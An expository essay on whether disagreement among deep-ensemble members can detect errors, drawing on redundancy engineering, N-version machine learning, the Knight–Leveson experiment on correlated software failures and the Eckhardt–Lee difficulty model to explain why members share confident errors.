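# Deep ensembles as redundant channels and the confident errors their members share

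## What redundant channels and deep ensembles are, and when disagreement reveals an error

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks, often five, that learn the same task from different random starting points and average their predictions. Engineers mostly build ensembles because the average is usually more accurate than a single member. Ensembles may also be useful for safety. If two members give different answers to the same question, at least one is wrong, and a system that compares their answers can stop, fall back on a simpler method or ask a person. Safety engineers have long checked sensors and flight computers in the same way.

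Checking for disagreement between ensemble members misses any mistake that they all make. Its usefulness therefore depends on how often separately trained networks make the same mistake and how much confidence they assign to the wrong answer.

### Channels, comparison and voting

Redundancy means building in more components than a job needs. Usually, several *channels* perform the same function in parallel, so that if one fails, the others can compensate for the failure or reveal it. If each of three channels fails on one demand in a hundred, and the failures are independent, all three fail together on one demand in a million.

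A spare is useful only if something detects that the original has failed. Butler (2008), in *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance*, a guide written for NASA, notes that a device that stops is easy to spot, while one that keeps running and produces wrong values is not. Engineers compare channels mainly to catch these wrong values. If two channels differ, something is wrong, but the comparison doesn't reveal which channel to believe, whereas a system with three or more channels can vote.

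Butler describes several kinds of vote. In an exact-match vote, the channels run identical computations on identical data, so any differing bit may mean a fault, and the voter passes on the majority value. In an averaging vote, the healthy channels produce close but unequal values, and the voter takes the median or an average of the middle values. If one of three channels is faulty, the median is still acceptable because it either comes from a healthy channel or lies between two healthy values. In a mechanical vote, each channel supplies part of the force on an actuator, and the healthy channels overpower the faulty one.

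Neural networks resemble the averaging case. Two good networks rarely produce exactly the same probabilities, so a small difference isn't evidence of an error, and someone has to decide how large a difference should count. Butler says that in ordinary hardware, too, it takes careful engineering to decide when a disagreement in a vote is good evidence of a fault.

Voting can mask errors, detect them, or do both. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009) define *masking* as ensuring correct operation despite an error. *Detection* means signaling that an error is present. A voter that outputs only the majority value masks the fault without reporting it. Avižienis et al., in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, warn that masking alone can hide a gradual loss of redundancy. For example, a three-channel system with one dead channel works as well as before until another channel dies.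 Practical designs therefore usually detect errors as well as mask them.

An alarm can sound when nothing is wrong, or fail to sound when the output is wrong. The second case is a *silent failure*. Avižienis et al. call it an unsignaled failure and use "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output. They measure a fault-tolerance technique by its *coverage*, the probability that it works given that an error has occurred. For an ensemble, *detection coverage* is the share of the ensemble's errors that the alarm flags. An alarm that sounds on every input has perfect coverage but is useless, so the figure means little without the alarm threshold and the operating conditions.

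### When one cause fails every channel

The one-in-a-million figure above depends on the channels failing independently. In a *common-cause failure*, several channels fail because of one shared cause, so their failures are not independent. Wood, Korsah and colleagues (2015), in *Taxonomy for Common-Cause Failure Vulnerability and Mitigation*, collect definitions from the nuclear industry and international standards. Under the functional-safety standard IEC 61508, a common-cause failure requires two or more separate channels to fail at the same time and cause the system to fail. Other definitions require only a shared cause and failures close together in time. Rausand and Lundteigen, in their lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, remark that there is still no generally accepted definition after almost five decades of analysis.

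In one example from their slides, two pressure sensors measure the same vessel through the same tap, and solids plug the tap. Both sensors now measure the pressure in the blocked pipe, so they may agree perfectly while the pressure in the vessel climbs. Rausand and Lundteigen call the solids the *root cause* and the tap the *coupling factor*, the shared property that exposes both sensors to that cause. Shared software, designs or maintenance crews can also couple channels. Reliability engineers often summarize such dependence in one number, the beta factor, which is the fraction of a channel's failures that they attribute to causes that make the whole group fail.

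A comparison can still reveal errors that share a cause. If the cause made one sensor read high and the other low, the difference would trip the alarm. Avižienis et al. call errors *similar* when the detection mechanism in use cannot tell them apart. They reserve the term common-mode failure for failures that similar errors cause, which are the dangerous ones for an alarm that relies on comparison.

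Design mistakes are especially likely to produce similar errors. Wood and colleagues describe how a latent fault can stay hidden in every copy of a system until some operating condition triggers it in all of them at once. According to Avižienis et al., identical channels work well against physical faults because engineers can assume that hardware components fail independently, but they do not work against reproducible design faults. Those faults call for *design diversity*, which means giving the channels separate designs and implementations.

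A trained network's mistakes resemble design faults much more than hardware wear. In normal operation, a network makes the same mistake each time it is given the same image, so an exact copy would be useless as a check on it. An ensemble falls between identical and diverse channels because its members share a design and a training set but have different learned weights. Only measurement can show how much independence those weights provide.

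Engineers need to know when disagreement reveals an error if they have to justify a design. A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, their causes and the safeguards against them. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) supports it with a table of the ways each component can fail, each rated for severity, frequency and likelihood of detection. An engineer who lists ensemble disagreement in that table as a means of detection is making a claim about its coverage.

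### How engineers train and average a deep ensemble

A neural network that classifies things takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each possible class. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step until the network's predictions fit a set of labelled examples. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the recipe that most later work follows:

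1. Choose a training loss that is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that the expected score is best when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. The standard cross-entropy loss qualifies.
2. Start each network from its own random weights. The suggested default is five networks.
3. Train each one separately on the entire training set, shuffled in its own random order.
4. Average the predicted probabilities.

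They also tried adversarial training, which adds slightly perturbed copies of the training inputs, but treated it as optional. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, left it out and studied ensembles whose members differ because of random initialisation. The method works because the training loss has many low points, and which one a network reaches depends on where it starts.

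In symbols, if member $m$ of $M$ gives the probabilities $p_m(x)$ for input $x$, the ensemble's prediction is

$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(x).$$

Averaging is a form of masking, and how well it masks depends on what is averaged. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (Bernardino and Aparicio, 2026) gives an example with three members whose log-odds for a class are 3, 3 and −7. The average is negative, so averaging log-odds rejects the class. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.95, 0.95 and 0.001, which average to about 0.63, so the usual rule of averaging probabilities accepts it. A probability cannot go below zero, which limits how far one extreme member can lower the average.

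Step 3, which trains every member on the full dataset, matters for safety because all the members' training data then has the same wrong labels and the same gaps. An older method, bagging, gives each member its own random resample of the data, drawn with replacement, which contains on average only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse, so they trained every member on all the data. They knew that correlation between members matters, and they cite a result that bounds the error of a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, by the strength of the trees and the correlation between them. In Rausand and Lundteigen's terms, the shared training set is a coupling factor, and the recipe keeps it because training on all the data makes each member better.

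### What entropy and disagreement measure

Fort and colleagues measure disagreement as the fraction of inputs on which two networks predict different labels. This is easy to understand but ignores confidence, so a member that gives a class 0.51 counts the same as one that gives it 0.99. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compare the predicted probabilities instead, using the variance across members and the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

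The second of these builds on *entropy*, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. For probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ over $K$ classes,

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k.$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For two classes, entropy is zero when one class has probability 1, and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, at fifty-fifty. Jensen–Shannon disagreement is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members. Moving one term across gives an identity:

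**entropy of the mean = average member entropy + Jensen–Shannon disagreement**

The doubt in the ensemble's final answer comes partly from doubt within the individual members and partly from disagreement among them. The disagreement term is never negative, because averaging the members' probabilities cannot give a result less spread out than those probabilities are on average. It is zero only when all members output the same probabilities.

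The example below shows what this means for an alarm, using a task with two classes and an ensemble of five members. Each row lists the probabilities that the members give to the *wrong* class. The mean is above one half in every row, so the ensemble's answer is always wrong.

| Members' probabilities for the wrong class | Mean | Entropy of the mean (nats) | Average member entropy (nats) | Disagreement (nats) |
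|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The middle row does not add up exactly because of rounding. The variance measure used by Abe and colleagues satisfies a similar identity, with a quadratic measure of uncertainty in place of entropy, and behaves the same way here. In the middle row, its total of 0.48 consists of 0.04 from the uncertainty of individual members and 0.44 from the differences between them.

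### Three kinds of ensemble error

Each row stands for a different kind of error. When three members confidently predict the wrong class and two confidently predict the right one, disagreement is large and reveals the error. When all five give the wrong class a probability of 0.55, there is no disagreement, but entropy is near its maximum, so an entropy alarm still detects the problem. When all five give the wrong class a probability of 0.98, disagreement is zero and entropy is low, so neither alarm detects the error.

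That last case is a *common-mode confident error*, an input on which every member gives the same wrong answer with confidence above the alarm threshold. If the system raises an alarm whenever confidence falls below 0.9, the five members at 0.98 produce a silent failure.

Entropy and disagreement depend only on the members' outputs, not on the true answer. Five members that each give the *right* class a probability of 0.98 produce the same entropy (0.10) and disagreement (0) as the confident error. Moving the threshold far enough to catch that error would therefore also flag every correct answer given with the same confidence, and for a good classifier that could be most of its answers.

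The same symmetry affects the middle row. If two members are sure of the wrong class and three of the right one, entropy and disagreement are again 0.67 and 0.58, but the ensemble's answer is correct. Averaging has masked the two members' errors, yet the disagreement still triggers an alarm. This is a false alarm if one is monitoring the output, but not if one is monitoring the members.

Real inputs do not always fit one row. If four members give the wrong class a probability of 0.98 and the fifth gives it 0.60, all five labels agree, but entropy rises to about 0.32 and disagreement to about 0.10. The threshold then determines whether the error is caught, which is another reason to state it along with the coverage.

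In a task with two classes, any two wrong members must agree, but with more classes they can disagree. One might mistake a cat for a dog while the other mistakes it for a frog, and their disagreement can raise the alarm even though neither is right. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) counts the two outcomes separately. Its worked example compares five models in pairs on three inputs, for 30 comparisons in total. In 12 of them both models are wrong and agree, for an "average wrong agreement" of 0.4; in 7 both are wrong and differ, for an "average wrong disagreement" of about 0.23. The first number is more useful to a safety engineer, but it is only a rough guide to common-mode confident errors, because it counts pairs, while the definition requires all five members to share the error, and it ignores confidence. Calculating it also requires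 the true labels, so it can describe a test set but cannot serve as an alarm in operation.

Other checks that need no labels have a similar limit. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) looks at pairs of models that judge both a claim and its opposite, exactly one of which is true. Accepting both is a contradiction that anyone can spot without knowing which one is true. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their verdicts are consistent and look the same as agreement on the truth.

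The value of an ensemble alarm depends on how many of the ensemble's errors are common-mode confident errors, and there are three main views on how useful disagreement is. The first is that disagreement deserves credit as a way to detect errors, because separately trained members often differ where they are wrong, especially on unfamiliar inputs. A more cautious view, which has roots in software engineering, is that this credit must be limited by how strongly the members' failures have been measured to depend on one another. The most sceptical view, which Abe et al. and Bernardino and Aparicio support in different ways, is that disagreement adds little to what confidence already provides.

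## The case for counting ensemble disagreement as detection

Engineers who count disagreement as detection rely on an account of where networks make mistakes. It has four steps:

1. Training pushes every member to fit the same examples. Where examples are plentiful, straying from them raises the training loss, so the members end up with nearly the same predictions.
2. Far from the examples, many different functions fit the training data equally well. The random starting weights and the order of the data then determine which of them a member learns.
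3. Members therefore give similar answers on familiar inputs and different answers on unfamiliar ones.
4. Networks also make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, so disagreement should be highest where errors are most common.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues illustrated the idea by training five networks on 20 noisy points from the curve $y = x^3$. The ensemble gave better predictions and uncertainty estimates than a single network, especially far from those points.

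Step 3 most needs evidence. The data leave members free to differ far from the examples, but nothing forces them to. Their shared architecture and training method might lead them all to extend a pattern in the same way. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which evaluates ensembles of networks that approximate engineering simulations, notes that highly correlated members produce a narrow spread even when their shared prediction is inaccurate, so engineers have to check that members respond differently on unfamiliar inputs.

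The members also have to disagree on the inputs that the ensemble gets wrong. Suppose an ensemble is wrong on 50 of 1,000 inputs and its members disagree on 100. Detection coverage is 100% if those 100 inputs include all 50 errors and zero if they include none, even though the members are equally diverse by the usual measure in both cases.

### The founding experiments

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested the idea by giving networks inputs from classes they had never seen. They trained a classifier on the MNIST handwritten digits and then showed it letters. No digit is the right answer for a letter, so the classifier's predictions should be as uncertain as possible.

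Adding members raised the entropy of the ensemble's prediction on letters. The entropy rose much faster than with Monte Carlo dropout, a method that takes less compute and runs one network many times while switching off random parts of it. Adding members doesn't change how uncertain a typical member is, so by the identity in the previous section, the extra entropy must come from disagreement. Uncertainty was also higher on unseen classes in two further tests, one with networks trained on house numbers and tested on photographs of objects, the other with networks trained on dogs and tested on everything else in ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

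They also tested something close to an alarm by mixing digits with letters, discarding every prediction below a confidence threshold and measuring accuracy on the rest. Dropout still gave some letters a confident label, so its accuracy stayed low even at high thresholds, while the ensemble's was much higher.

Averaging alone removed far fewer errors. On ImageNet, a single network's top answer was wrong 22.2% of the time. Averaging five networks reduced this to 19.1%, and averaging ten reduced it to 18.7%. Five members masked about one error in seven, so most errors remained to be detected.

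One result from the letter test shows where the four-step argument can fail. The members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. The letter is unfamiliar because no training image contained it, but it is close to many training images labeled 1, so the training data lead the members to the same wrong answer.

### Ensembles on shifted data

Letters are an extreme case. More often, a deployed network receives inputs from the classes it knows, but of lower quality than its training data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested this on a large scale in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, comparing ensembles of ten networks with single networks, dropout and several other methods. For images, they applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each to ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

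Their main measure was *expected calibration error*, the average gap between how confident a classifier is and how often it is right. If it gives 90% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time, the gap is 0.2. The table shows the median and upper quartile across the distorted versions of each dataset. Temperature scaling corrects a single network's confidence by rescaling it using ordinary held-out data.

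| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

In the median case, dropout and the ensemble perform similarly. The ensemble's advantage is clearest at the upper quartile, where the other methods are badly overconfident. To check whether the advantage came simply from ten networks being larger than one, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the single and dropout networks, and found no improvement under medium or heavy distortion. Most of the ensemble's benefit came from the first five members.

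The pattern mostly held for other kinds of data. Among text classifiers trained on ten newsgroup topics, only ensembles gave consistently higher entropy on posts about ten other topics. But another method did best on distorted digits, and dropout did better than ensembles on advertising data once the corruption became severe.

These results support the use of ensembles, but they are weaker evidence that disagreement detects errors. Ovadia and colleagues measured the confidence of the averaged prediction, which combines disagreement between members with each member's own uncertainty. Calibration is also an average over many predictions, so a perfectly calibrated classifier is still wrong on 5% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence. An alarm that triggers when confidence falls below 90% misses all of those errors.

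Every method also got worse as the data shifted further. The hardest test used DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria that the networks were trained on and 60 that they weren't. Ensembles did best, but they were still wrong on more than 35% of the sequences to which they gave at least 90% confidence. With a 90% threshold for accepting answers, those errors would have been silent failures.

### More recent evidence that disagreement responds to errors

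Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, measured disagreement directly. They trained three networks, identical except for their random seeds, to outline brain tumours in MRI scans. They then degraded 271 scans that none of the networks had seen, for example by blurring them or adding a brightness gradient.

Under the strongest gradient, a single network's calibration error rose by about 25% but its average uncertainty rose by only about 5%, so its uncertainty barely reflected the growing error. Disagreement among the three ensemble members rose by about 23% under the same gradient and 31% under the strongest blur.

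This is good evidence that disagreement can reveal a bad scan, but weaker evidence that it can reveal a particular mistake. As the images got worse, the uncertainty scores became slightly worse at picking out the wrong voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan). Even a large percentage rise in disagreement may not be a reliable alarm if disagreement already varies widely among clean scans. On undegraded scans, the ensemble brought only small improvements. On the competition's official test scans, a related ensemble often missed small secondary tumours, but Shet and colleagues couldn't check whether a case-level signal would have flagged those cases.

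An older experiment gives another reason for optimism when there are many classes. In *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data*, Chan, Narayanan and colleagues deliberately corrupted training sets and trained networks with different architectures on them. In one example, they mislabeled 30% of a set of German traffic-sign images. One network then classified a 70 km/h sign as a right-hand curve, but four of the seven networks in the ensemble still classified it correctly.

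When 50% of the labels were wrong, four of the seven models misread the sign. Each of the four chose a different wrong answer, so the system could detect the disagreement and alert the driver. Chan and colleagues also found that picking the most popular answer worked about as well as requiring a majority, and concluded that different models typically don't choose the same wrong answer.

However, their method makes that result more likely, because they chose the labels to corrupt at random and the errors followed no consistent pattern. If the people labelling the images had consistently confused two signs, all seven networks would have learned from the same mistake.

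### N-version machine learning

Safety engineers reached a similar position through N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification. Machida, a computer scientist at the University of Tsukuba, adapted the method to trained models in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (2019). He proposed running different models on the same input, the same model on different inputs (such as images from two cameras), or both.

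The accompanying mathematics does not assume independence. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the sets of inputs on which two models err, their overlap is

$$\alpha = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{\min(|E_1|, |E_2|)},$$

and the chance that both err on the same input is $\alpha$ times the error rate of the better model. Suppose each model is wrong 20% of the time. Independent errors would give $\alpha = 0.2$ and a joint error rate of 4%. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the rate is 10%, and with $\alpha = 1$ the second model adds nothing.

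A companion paper, *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* (Machida, 2019), measured the overlap. It defines *coverage of errors* as the share of test inputs that at least one model gets right, and *certainty* as the share that all of them get right. Coverage of errors differs from detection coverage but helps to estimate it. On 10,000 MNIST digits, the best single model was right on 98.91%, while at least one of three different kinds of model was right on 99.34%. The best model made 109 errors, and on 43 of them another model had the right answer. Comparing the three would have flagged those 43 errors (39%), plus any on which the models gave different wrong digits.

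Machida concluded that diverse models are "primarily useful for detecting prediction errors". Majority voting was less reliable, since three models didn't always outperform the best one. Later work has still often used the extra models for voting. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) combined three traffic-sign networks and used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to give more weight to those whose mistakes were less dangerous. They left out FMEA's detection rating because the system works in real time, so their analysis didn't count the ensemble's ability to detect errors.

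### N-version object detection

Driving systems have to find several objects in an image, not just name one. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, extended the two measures to this task. For an image $x$, let $E_i(x)$ contain detector $i$'s errors, both the objects it missed and the ones it reported falsely, and let $O(x)$ contain all real and falsely reported objects. Over a set $S$ of images,

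$$\text{Cov}_{OD} = 1 - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\frac{|\bigcap_i E_i(x)|}{|O(x)|}, \qquad \text{Cer}_{OD} = 1 - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\frac{|\bigcup_i E_i(x)|}{|O(x)|}.$$

$\text{Cov}_{OD}$ falls when all detectors make the same error, and $\text{Cer}_{OD}$ falls when any of them makes one. Suppose an image contains a person, a bicycle and a dog. If two detectors both find the person, only one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog, $\text{Cov}_{OD}$ is 2/3 and $\text{Cer}_{OD}$ is 1/3. The difference between them is the share of objects on which some detectors are right and others wrong. Comparing the detectors can reveal errors on these objects, but it can't reveal that both missed the dog.

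Nagao and Machida tested this in a driving simulator. With one detector and one camera, both measures were 0.806. Giving the same detector images from five cameras raised $\text{Cov}_{OD}$ to 0.903 and lowered $\text{Cer}_{OD}$ to 0.687. With five different detectors on one camera, $\text{Cov}_{OD}$ was 0.956 and $\text{Cer}_{OD}$ was 0.628. Errors common to all versions fell from 19.4% of objects to 9.7% with the extra cameras and 4.4% with the extra detectors.

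Voting did not always improve the output. With five cameras, all three voting rules tested scored below the single central camera on a standard accuracy measure. The correct detections were usually in the set, but the vote didn't reliably select them. This fits Machida's earlier view that the extra versions are more useful for revealing errors than for correcting them.

The figures probably make the ensemble look somewhat better than it is. A false detection by only one detector enlarges $O(x)$ without adding to the shared errors, so it raises $\text{Cov}_{OD}$. If two detectors miss the same two of ten real objects, the score is 0.8. If one of them also reports ten objects that aren't there, the score rises to 0.9, although both still miss those two. The results also come from a single simulated town.

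### Two networks in a test vehicle

In *Mitigating potential deviations*, automotive guidance on the University of York's website, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov apply the same reasoning to the design of a modified golf cart meant to work as a taxi on private land. They suggest recognising objects with two implementations of a convolutional neural network. A stereo camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, provide two distance readings. They describe this use of diverse components as "eliminating one type of common cause failure".

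The wording is suitably narrow. A second network can expose a programming mistake or badly trained weights in the first, but it may miss mistakes that come from a training set or camera they share.

The design therefore also compares object recognition with distance measurement. If the networks detect an object, the distance sensors should return a plausible distance, and if the networks detect nothing, the sensors should return no distance. Bloomfield and colleagues warn engineers not to assume that failures are independent, and recommend estimating the correlation from experiments where possible.

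### Useful detection without independent failures

Some advocates claim more than the case for detection needs. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) describes deep ensembles as combining models that "make independent errors". Machida rejects that assumption, as do Bloomfield and colleagues.

In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) ran pairs of digit classifiers on 10,000 test images and accepted an answer only when both networks gave it. In one pair, a convolutional network made 42 errors and a simpler, fully connected network made 160. If those errors were independent, we would expect both networks to be wrong on fewer than one image. Their tables imply that both were wrong on 25, and that they chose the same wrong digit on 19 of those.

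The networks' errors are therefore far from independent, but comparing the networks still flagged 23 of the convolutional network's 42 errors, a detection coverage of 55%. It also rejected 135 images that the convolutional network had classified correctly. Comparing two fully connected networks that differed only in numerical precision flagged 39 of the better one's 151 errors, or 26%. Doran and Reif judged that redundancy had "limited success" in reducing dangerous errors.

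## The case from software engineering that separately built versions fail together

Doran and Reif's digit classifiers shared far more errors than chance would explain. Software engineers met the same problem in the 1980s, when they tested the main assumption behind N-version programming, that programs written by separate teams would fail independently.

Some early systems used a second program only as an alarm. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs stayed too far apart for too long. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if the outputs of two programs differed. The safety of both systems depended on how often the two programs made the same mistake.

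### The 1986 experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, each wrote a program from the same specification. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to read simulated radar points, check 15 geometric conditions (for example, whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius) and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students all worked in Pascal and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

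Each finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson generated a different set for each program, because a common test would have filtered the same faults out of all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on the same one million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Each program produced 241 values per case, and it failed a case if any value was wrong. Since every case stood for an unusual event on the radar, they estimated that a million cases represented about 20 years of use.

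The individual programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 cases, just under 1% of the total. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight programs failed.

Some joint failures would occur even if the programs were independent, so Knight and Leveson calculated how many to expect. If program $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, the chances that none of the programs fails and that exactly one fails are

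$$P_0 = \prod_i (1-p_i), \qquad P_1 = \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1-p_j),$$

and the chance that two or more fail is $1 - P_0 - P_1$. With the observed failure rates, this comes to about 127 cases in a million, a tenth of the actual number. Their test statistic, which measures the excess in standard deviations, was 100.51. A value of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

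Shared teaching doesn't explain the result. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault turned up in programs from both universities. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Californian program failed on all of them.

### The mistakes behind the joint failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Faults in only one program were often ordinary slips. One student used the wrong variable to index an array, which caused 1,297 failures. Another forgot to set a function's result on one path through the code, which caused 607.

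The shared faults were mostly subtler. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. Other students, checking whether three points lie on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those cases.

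Programs that share a fault don't always fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program that contained it, but it made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times. Conversely, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently different logical errors caused correlated failures, which suggests that some inputs are difficult for several parts of a solution. Two neural networks can likewise fail on the same image even if nobody can find a common flaw in their weights.

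Testing may also leave shared faults behind. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) describes an experiment on reactor-shutdown software in which the specification caused only 12 of the 104 faults found. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, 10 of them from the specification. Testing had removed most of the programmers' individual mistakes but few of the faults the specification caused.

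### The critics and the reply

Avižienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and his former students Kelly, Lyu and Joseph argued that Knight and Leveson's experiment had tested a casual classroom process instead of proper N-version programming. They said that the programmers were students, the task was small, the acceptance test was short and the rules for keeping programmers apart were too loose. They also cited their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which six programs in six languages had very few identical faults.

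Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), answered these points in turn:

- **Quality.** Their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates.
- **Isolation.** They had used the same rules as the UCLA group, and some of their programmers lived 3,000 miles apart.
- **Students.** All of the university experiments relied on students. One of their own participants had over ten years of professional experience, and that program's failures still correlated with those of a student who had none.
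- **Conflicting results.** The UCLA group had counted identical faults but never tested whether failures were independent. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ.

The best support for their position came from a later experiment led by NASA. Kelly took part, and the 20 programs were written using a method close to the critics' own. The results also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

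Bishop argues that the missile task may exaggerate the effect because it combines many conditions with a logical OR, which hides a wrong "false" whenever another condition is true. Two programs with unrelated faults therefore tend to fail on the same inputs, those where no other condition is true. Bishop estimates that this could multiply joint failures by ten or even a hundred, and suggests that the task may be close to a worst case. However, the NASA task hid few faults in this way, and a group of three of its programs was still only about four times as reliable as a single one on average. The dependence is therefore not unique to the missile task, although its strength varies between tasks.

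One of Joseph's objections was that Knight and Leveson counted a three-program system as failing whenever two of its programs failed, even if the two wrong outputs differed. They replied that a system has failed if it can't deliver the right output, since otherwise a program that aborted every time would count as perfectly reliable. That definition is right for a flight computer that has to keep working, but too strict for an alarm with a safe fallback, because two different wrong outputs would set the alarm off. The 1,255 joint failures are therefore an upper limit on the cases where two programs could have agreed on a wrong output.

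### Why separate development does not produce independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why separately written programs should fail together. They treat each program, or version, as a random draw from all the programs that developers might write for the task. Their central quantity, now usually called the *difficulty function*, $\theta(x)$, is the probability that a randomly drawn version fails on input $x$. An input on which one version in ten fails has a difficulty of 0.1.

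The derivation is short, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, set it out clearly:

1. Choose one input $x$ and draw two versions separately. Knowing that the first fails on $x$ says nothing more about the second, because $\theta(x)$ already describes how hard $x$ is. The chance that both fail on it is therefore $\theta(x)^2$.
2. In use, the inputs vary. Averaging over the inputs that the system meets gives the overall chance that both versions fail, $E[\theta^2]$.
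3. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. Rearranging gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

$E[\theta]$ is the average failure rate of a single version, so two versions would fail together at a rate of $E[\theta]^2$ if their failures were independent. The actual rate exceeds this by the variance of $\theta$, which can't be negative and is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Since real tasks have easy and hard inputs, versions drawn from the same process fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their programmers never communicate. One version's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes it more likely that the other has failed too.

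A simple example shows how large the excess can be. Suppose that $\theta$ is 0.001 on 99% of inputs and 0.9 on the other 1%. A single version then fails on about 1.0% of inputs:

$$E[\theta] = 0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.9 \approx 0.0100.$$

Two versions fail together on about 0.81%:

$$E[\theta^2] = 0.99 \times 0.001^2 + 0.01 \times 0.9^2 \approx 0.0081.$$

If versions failed independently, two would both fail on 0.01% of inputs, and five would all fail on one input in ten billion. The rate for two is about 80 times higher than that, and all five fail on about 0.59% of inputs. Nearly all of these joint failures come from the hard 1% of inputs.

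The result depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the versions. If the hard inputs made up 5% of the total instead of 1%, all five versions would fail together about five times as often, with no change to the code. An estimate of dependence from one set of operating conditions may therefore be badly wrong for another.

### The floor that extra versions cannot lower

In the example, adding versions reduces the number of unanimous failures, but the reduction is slower the closer $\theta$ is to 1 on the hard inputs. The table gives the share of inputs on which every version fails, with $\theta$ still at 0.001 on the easy 99%. The independence column uses the failure rate from the original example.

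| Number of versions | If failures were independent | Hard inputs at θ = 0.9 | Hard inputs at θ = 0.99 | Hard inputs at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.09% | 1.10% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.81% | 0.98% | 1.00% |
| 5 | 0.00000001% | 0.59% | 0.95% | 1.00% |
| 20 | practically 0 | 0.12% | 0.82% | 1.00% |

If $\theta$ is exactly 1 on some inputs, every version fails on them, and adding versions can't bring the failure rate below the share of such inputs. If $\theta$ is 0.99 instead, there is no strict floor, but twenty versions still leave three quarters of the failures on those inputs. With only five versions, an engineer would see no practical difference between the two cases.

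Majority voting stops improving sooner as versions are added. Eckhardt and Lee show that, as the number of versions grows, the majority becomes nearly certain to fail on every input where $\theta$ is above one half, because most versions fail there. The vote removes almost all of the errors on easier inputs. In the original example, a single version is wrong on 0.999% of inputs, a vote among three on 0.972% and a vote among five on 0.991%. With very many versions, the error rate approaches 1%, slightly worse than that of a single version.

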